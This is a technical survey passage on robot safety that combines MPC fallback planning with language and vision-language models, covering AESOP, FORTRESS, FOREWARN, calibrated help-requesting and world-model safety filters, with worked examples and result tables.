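A drone that knows its position exactly may still plan a route to a landing pad covered in burning debris, because neither its state nor its failure set includes fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) describes AESOP, a system for handling such hazards. AESOP has a fast check for unusual situations and a slower language model that decides how to respond. Bajcsy uses it as a case study of MPC in monitoring and fallback planning.

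For the fast check, an object detector describes the scene in words, such as "drone on the red box". An embedding model turns the description into a vector $e$, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The check compares $e$ with stored vectors $e_i$ from earlier, uneventful flights. The simplest anomaly score is

$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e}{\|e_i\|\,\|e\|},$$

which is high if nothing the robot has seen before resembles the current scene. To set the threshold, the researchers compare each stored observation with all the others and choose a value that 95% of them stay below.

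An unusual scene may be harmless, so an alarm only starts the second stage. Given the description and a list of options, the language model chooses whether the robot should continue or go to one of several recovery sets. The policies for these sets may use the full state, unlike those in Fallback-Safe MPC. AESOP assumes that the robot can still locate itself, so it would not protect a robot whose camera image has frozen.

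### Keeping several recovery sets within reach

The language model needs seconds to answer, and by then a moving robot may have passed the place where it should have stopped. AESOP therefore plans one trajectory for the task and one for each recovery set $\mathcal{X}_R^i$. Let $T$ be the horizon, and let $K < T$ be the largest number of steps the language model may take. With superscript 0 for the task trajectory, the problem is

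$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & C(x^0, u^0) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x^i_{T+1} \in \mathcal{X}_R^i \quad \text{for every recovery plan } i, \\
& u^i_0 = u^0_0 \quad \text{for every recovery plan } i, \\
& u^i_j = u^{i'}_j \quad \text{for } j < K \text{ and all recovery plans } i, i',
\end{aligned}
$$

along with the dynamics and the usual constraints. All the plans share their first action, so the robot can switch to a recovery plan at the next cycle. The recovery plans also share their first $K$ actions, called consensus steps, so the robot can start on them before it knows which one the language model will choose.

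Suppose a robot is rolling down a corridor at 4 m/s when an alarm reports a perception failure. It may stop either in a bay 5 to 7 m ahead or in a hall that begins 12 m ahead, but it must keep the doorway between them clear. The language model needs 1.5 s to choose. If the robot holds its speed, it covers 6 m in that time and needs another 4 m to stop, so it can no longer stop in the bay. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s², it covers 4.9 m and slows to 2.5 m/s. It can then stop in the bay, 6.4 m from where it started, or continue to the hall. If it continues at 2.5 m/s, it comes to rest in the hall about 5 s after the alarm, so the planning horizon has to be at least that long.

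While the robot waits for the answer, the planner shortens $K$ and $T$ by one at each step. The remaining part of each old plan therefore still solves the problem, and the robot keeps every option it had when the alarm went off.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, the robot always satisfies its constraints and can always reach at least one recovery set. If the language model selects a recovery set, the robot reaches it within $T+1$ steps of the alarm. If the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the robot returns to its task with its recovery plans intact. The proof assumes that the dynamics model is exact, that there are no disturbances, and that the language model returns one of the offered options within $K$ steps.

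A weakness of this theorem is that it guarantees only one reachable recovery set. If the only landing site within reach is full of people, the language model has no good option. In the simulations, the planner therefore considered only combinations of at least two recovery sets. This worked throughout, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a combination always exists.

### Delays in simulation and in flight

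The simulated drone had 12 state variables, four landing sites and a speed limit of 1.5 m/s along each axis. The horizon was 4 s and the language model could take up to 1.5 s. In each of 500 runs, a hazard appeared after 1 to 4 s.

| Planner | Runs in which the drone reached the chosen landing site |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan after the answer | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
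| AESOP | 100% |

The second planner is a modified Fallback-Safe MPC that continues its task until the language model answers. The original would have started its fallback at the alarm, so the 23% figure doesn't measure the original's safety. The test also checked only whether the drone reached the chosen site, not whether that site was the right choice.

In a later test, a real drone had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as alternatives. When another drone occupied the red box, the test drone landed on the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. The table shows how long each component took. The language models ran in the cloud, and everything else ran on a small onboard computer.

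| Component | Average time |
|---|---|
| MPC solver | 23 ms |
| Object detector | 25 ms |
| Embedding model with 110 million parameters | 28 ms |
| Embedding model with 7 billion parameters | 320 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 18.9 s |

To choose $K$, the researchers queried GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 times and used 4.3 s, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. No answer was late during the flights, but about one in twenty would be late over a long deployment, and the theorem doesn't cover late answers. The drone's horizon was 10 s, so it could not have waited for GPT-4. Both models are long outdated, but any model that reasons for seconds causes the same problem. Iqbal's braking deadline does cover late answers.

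### Missed hazards and needless fallbacks

Fallback-Safe MPC sets its threshold using recorded faults, which limits the share of faults it misses. AESOP uses safe observations instead, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards. AESOP has the advantage of not needing examples of disasters, which are rare and varied.

Even with a limit on their rate, false alarms can be frequent. If 5% of ordinary observations exceed the threshold and the robot checks ten per second, it gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. The language model can dismiss these alarms, but the robot slows down each time to keep its fallback plans feasible.

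A hazard gets a response only if both stages recognise it. In AESOP's driving test, the better text-based check caught 95% of anomalies. In a separate test with descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and for 10% of the harmless ones. If one system had the 95% and 89% rates and its errors were independent, it would fail to respond to about 15% of hazards. Current language models should do better at the second stage, but they can't respond to a hazard that the first stage has missed.

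The fast check also depends on perception. For the driving test, the researchers corrected the object detector's mistakes before passing on its descriptions. Without these corrections, accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. The detector had learned from photographs and often misread the simulated images, which is the same kind of failure the monitor is supposed to catch.

Changed surroundings also cause false alarms. Removing the roads with anomalies from the stored experience raised the false alarm rate on ordinary scenes from 5% to 19% for the text-based check, and from 5% to 57% for a check that compared images directly. The image check's rate rose that much because images of an unfamiliar road look new even if nothing on it is unusual.

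### Finding places to go

AESOP's designers specify the recovery sets by hand. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025), automates part of this work. The designer writes only a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks suitable roofs in the camera image and the drone stores their positions. A second model lists about ten dangers to expect, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, FORTRESS compares descriptions of the surroundings with this list and plans a path that avoids the dangerous areas.

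The slow steps happen before the alarm. On a drone, marking the roofs took 5.8 s and listing the dangers took 4 to 16 s, depending on the model. After the alarm, recognising dangerous areas took 11 ms and planning took 1.3 s.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe landing plans in more than 90% of cases. A planner based on AESOP, which avoided only physical contact, chose paths close to people and fire engines. A second planner, based on the method of Santos and colleagues, kept 4 m from every detected object and often found no path.

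Accuracy in recognising danger depended heavily on the embedding model. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe descriptions it classified correctly and the share of unsafe ones. The boat and car descriptions were synthetic, and the others came from a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction.

| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
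| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking the reasoning model o4-mini directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

No embedding model was best on all three, so a designer would need labelled examples of danger to choose one. Even the best model for the ANYmal missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions.

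FORTRESS starts planning only after the alarm, so it lacks AESOP's main guarantee that the robot can still reach a landing site. Planning takes 1.3 s, during which a robot moving at 4 m/s would travel about 5 m, and it may no longer be able to reach a stored site. Ganai and colleagues also assume that a separate monitor raises the alarm, and they treat dangerous areas as fixed circles.

At sea, the fallback only has to last until a person takes over. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) designed the fallback in *Foundation models on the bridge* around a draft International Maritime Organization code, which requires that an operator can override an autonomous ship at any time. After an alert, a network marks the water in a camera image, and the system draws up to 15 short, straight paths across that water. A vision-language model selects either one of these paths or the option to hold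 position. The vessel also holds its position if the model's answer is invalid or late.

The vessel follows the path at one knot, so it moves about 10 m in 20 s. Early experiments on inland vessels suggest that operators need more than 20 s to take over.

Christensen and colleagues tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes with diving flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real images. The model's choices matched human judgement more often than those of rules based only on geometry, and took the vessel further from fires. Models that responded in under 10 s interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. However, the system makes only one choice per alert and uses the same camera to find open water and judge the danger, so if the camera fails, the proposed paths may be wrong as well.

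Vehicles can usually stop, land or hold their position. Bajcsy points out that recovery zones are a less natural idea for robot arms, because an arm that freezes while pouring coffee keeps pouring. Recent work on arms therefore concentrates on predicting failure. *SAFE* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) study how to detect failures in *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of a particular action, and *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) adds a recovery controller to a failure predictor without retraining the underlying model. Another option, which requires no recovery set, is to predict the outcomes of several candidate actions and let a vision-language model choose among them.

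## Planning with learned world models and vision-language models

A robot arm can fail without hitting anything. Suppose a guest asks it for a cup of water. If the arm lifts the cup by the rim, one of its fingers ends up in the water, so the handle is the better choice. But if there is oil on the handle, the rim is better.

This is hard to express as a standard MPC problem. An engineer would need a failure set containing every state with a finger in the water, and a different set once there is oil on the handle. The dynamics would have to include the contact between soft fingers and a cup, or how a bag of chips deforms under pressure. As with the arm pouring coffee, there is also no obvious terminal set.

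### Learned parts in an MPC loop

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, keep the structure of MPC but replace its parts with learned ones. Their system, FOREWARN, starts from a task policy that can already do the task in several ways but often picks the wrong one. Given $K$ plans sampled from this policy and a task description $\ell$ in ordinary language, it looks for

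$$\mathbf{a}^\star = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a} \in \{\mathbf{a}^1, \dots, \mathbf{a}^K\}} \mathbb{E}\big[R(\mathbf{o}; \ell)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the sequence of observations that plan $\mathbf{a}$ would lead to and $R$ measures how well that sequence fits the description.

| Part of the MPC problem | Replacement in FOREWARN |
|---|---|
| Measured state | A compressed summary of the camera images and the arm's position |
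| Dynamics | A world model, a neural network that predicts how this summary changes with the robot's actions |
| Constraints and cost | The task description, which a vision-language model compares with the predicted outcomes |
| Optimiser | Sampling plans from the task policy and picking one |
| Terminal set | None |

The robot makes a decision in four steps:

1. The task policy samples 100 plans, and the system groups similar ones into six candidates.
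2. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next 64 states.
3. The vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same model reads the six sentences and the task description, and selects a plan.

The arm then executes the whole plan without replanning, unlike in ordinary MPC. In a task with two phases, such as picking up a fork and placing it in a bowl, FOREWARN selects a plan once per phase.

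For each task, the policy learned from 100 demonstrations given by remote control. The world model's data also included 250 runs of the policy, many of them failures, because the world model has to predict what bad plans lead to. The vision-language model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, could not interpret the world model's states at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on handwritten descriptions of recorded runs.

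### Changing the task in words

A real robot arm had to perform three tasks: serve the cup of water, pick up a bag of chips without crushing them, and put a fork into a bowl while keeping it clean enough to eat with. The researchers then changed the descriptions so that a different behaviour became correct. In the new descriptions, the cup's handle had oil on it, the bag must not slip, and the arm had to grip as much of the fork as possible. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

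| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, changed | Bag, changed | Fork, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| World model and success classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| World model and language model, no descriptions | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Language model without world model | 40% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

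The classifier in the third row learned from runs labelled as successes or failures under the original task descriptions. It matched FOREWARN until the task changed, then did worse than the policy alone. A stored value function has the same problem when the failure set changes, whereas FOREWARN needed only a new sentence describing the task. Santos and colleagues also let people change the rules in words, but their system had to turn each rule into an area on the floor, which would not work for a rule against putting a finger in the water.

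The intermediate descriptions matter too. The method in the fourth row uses the same world model and the same kind of language model, but its language model learned to output the number of a good plan directly, without the descriptions. When the task changed, this method did no better than the policy alone, and on the cup task it did worse.

FOREWARN correctly described 87% of cup outcomes and 75% of bag outcomes. Without a world model, the fine-tuned language model correctly described 37% and 36%. GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned, reached only 61% and 43% even when given images of the actual outcomes, because it often misjudged where the gripper touched the object. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help judging contact.

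The researchers also used FOREWARN as a monitor that judges whether a single plan will fail. Averaged over the cup and bag tasks, its accuracy was 83% under the original descriptions and 75% under the changed ones, while the classifier's fell from 85% to 23%. An error rate of one in four is acceptable for choosing a better grasp, but far too high for a monitor that has to prevent injuries.

A decision takes 3.7 s, and the world model accounts for only 0.1 s of it. The arm can wait that long in front of a cup, but a robot rolling at 4 m/s would cover almost 15 m in that time.

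### Rejecting every plan

The original FOREWARN assumes that at least one of the six candidates is good. It cannot reject all six, as a planner can when its planning problem is infeasible, so if every candidate is bad, it selects the least bad one.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) adds a "none of the above" option. Vision-language models tend to be overconfident, however, and may still select a plan when the instruction is ambiguous or no plan fits. The method therefore also uses conformal prediction, the calibration technique from Fallback-Safe MPC, to decide which options remain plausible.

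The researchers labelled the correct options in 80 task runs. Each run's score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any decision. To include all the correct options 85% of the time, they set the threshold $\hat q$ to the 69th-smallest of the 80 scores. During operation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.65, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 35%. Someone has asked it to put a cup away, and there are two bins.

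| Left bin | Right bin | None of the above | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | Uses the left bin |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | Asks which bin the person means |
| 10% | 5% | 85% | Asks a person to take over the controls |

This works only if the probabilities reflect the actual ambiguity. If a person asks for a block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all the sampled plans use the right hole, the model tends to choose the right hole with great confidence. Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the person might mean, then rate the options under each meaning $\theta$, and combine the results:

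$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \ell).$$

If the model gives a 40% probability to the person being left-handed, it also gives about 40% to "none of the above", since no sampled plan uses the left hole. With the threshold from the example, the robot would ask.

The table shows results for a real arm that had to put a cup into one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. In the trials not shown, the robot asked for help instead of acting.

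| Method | Clear: succeeded | Clear: acted and failed | Ambiguous: succeeded | Ambiguous: acted and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 35% | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| FOREWARN with a "none" option | 80% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 5% | 65% | 10% |
| Calibrated, after learning | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |

FOREWARN could also reject every plan in this test, so the improvement in the third row comes from the calibration and the questions. For the last row, the robot learned from the moments when a person took over. A small extra network learned to correct the policy's actions, and the robot applied these corrections to only half of its samples to keep the old behaviours available. People controlled the arm for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several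 copies of its policy disagreed.

After learning, the robot acted and failed in four ambiguous trials, up from two before. These counts are too small to show a trend, but a more capable policy does have more opportunities to be wrong. The calibration also has to be repeated whenever the policy changes.

The method's theorem guarantees, with at least 85% probability, that the set of remaining options contains all the correct ones. The theorem assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are right, and that new tasks resemble the calibration runs. The instructions in the tests on the real arm came from the same list used for calibration, so the results don't show how well the guarantee holds for new wording.

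### Horizons for seeing and feeling

Many learned policies plan only a fraction of a second ahead. Yuan and colleagues found that the verifier often cannot distinguish the outcomes of such short plans. Just after the arm has lifted the cup, for example, a plan for the left bin looks almost the same as a plan for the right bin. They therefore use the world model to extend the plans. The policy proposes a few actions, the world model predicts the resulting camera image, and the policy continues from that image, repeating the process until the plans have clearly diverged. However, any error in a predicted image also affects the actions that follow.

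In the example of the robot and the wall, a collision went undetected because the horizon was too short. Here, the plan may contain no danger, but the verifier has no basis for choosing.

A short horizon is better for some outcomes. When a robot squeezes a pipette, the force on its fingers over the next few steps matters, and cameras barely show it. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaL, which uses separate horizons for vision and touch. It first samples ten plans and selects one based on its predicted images over 16 steps. It then adjusts the first 8 steps so that the predicted touch-sensor signal better matches a phrase such as "grasp lightly". The adjusted plan stays close to the selected one but may not be one of the original ten.

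ViTaL was tested on a real arm that wiped a whiteboard, inserted a peg with about 1 mm of clearance and transferred liquid with a pipette. It raised overall success by 51% over the policy alone, and by at least 33% over methods that used only vision or only touch. Simply adding the two scores worked less well, because the visual score could outweigh the touch score and lead to plans with poor contact. On pairs of predicted outcomes, the visual score agreed with human preferences 85% of the time and the touch score 82%.

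### Plans the policy never samples

A numerical optimiser can find a manoeuvre that nobody has demonstrated. A verifier that selects among samples can't. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's plans would work, the probability that at least one of $K$ independent samples works is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

Ten samples are enough 65% of the time when $p = 10\%$, but only 10% of the time when $p = 1\%$. If the policy has never learned the right behaviour, more samples don't help.

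In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in simulation with their system, SEAL. Its policy writes its next subgoal, such as picking up the soup, and then samples action sequences. SEAL runs them in parallel copies of the simulator, and GPT-4o checks whether the final image matches the subgoal. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

Going from one sample to ten raised success by 15% on new combinations of learned skills, with diminishing returns. On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs. With a different camera viewpoint and background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. SEAL predicted outcomes with the simulator itself, so errors in a learned world model can't have caused the drop. The remaining causes are poor proposals and verifier mistakes.

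### Confidently wrong predictions

On a real robot, the world model adds its own errors. Wu, Tian and colleagues name the model's imprecise predictions as the main cause of FOREWARN's failures. A common safeguard is to train several prediction networks and distrust their predictions when they disagree, but the networks can all be wrong in the same way.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The world model's training data did not include the zone. Its prediction networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, so a safety filter that relied on their disagreement let the car crash.

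Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. It uses an HJ value function that a network learned on the world model's states. The filter takes the function's lowest value within a certain distance of the predicted state, and it increases that distance when recent predictions have been wrong. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

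They also tested the filter on recorded motions of a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. Each step took about 40 ms.

The method's theorem limits only how often the prediction error exceeds the allowed distance. With the settings used for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that this happens in at most 40% of 170 steps. Cao and Bansal state that the filter has no formal safety guarantee. The filter also reacts only after a prediction has failed, which may be too late if the first error causes the robot to knock over a vase.

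### Selection without a fallback

FOREWARN could make the same comparison while the arm executes a plan, but it would have nothing safe to switch to. Without a terminal set there is no recursive feasibility, so a good choice now doesn't guarantee a good choice later. If the arm picks up the fork by the wrong end, every plan for placing it in the bowl may violate the instruction.

When Yuan and colleagues' system rejects every plan, the arm waits for a person. Waiting was harmless in their tests because the arm either hadn't yet grasped the object or was holding it securely, but an arm that is already pouring can't wait. An engineer could require every plan to end in a pose that the arm can hold, which would serve as a simple terminal set. The robot would still depend on a learned model to predict whether it will reach that pose.

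AESOP also lets a language model choose, but only among recovery sets that its MPC planner has already found to be within reach. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes the same contrast. Learned verifiers are easy to query and cover many tasks, but a high score from them is weaker evidence than a passed formal check, which covers only what an engineer has managed to write down. One of the surveyed methods lets a robot arm move near a person only if it can still stop before the person comes within its range. A robot could run such a check on whichever plan the vision-language model selects. This would protect the person from a collision, but the robot would still depend on the learned models to keep its gripper out of the water.
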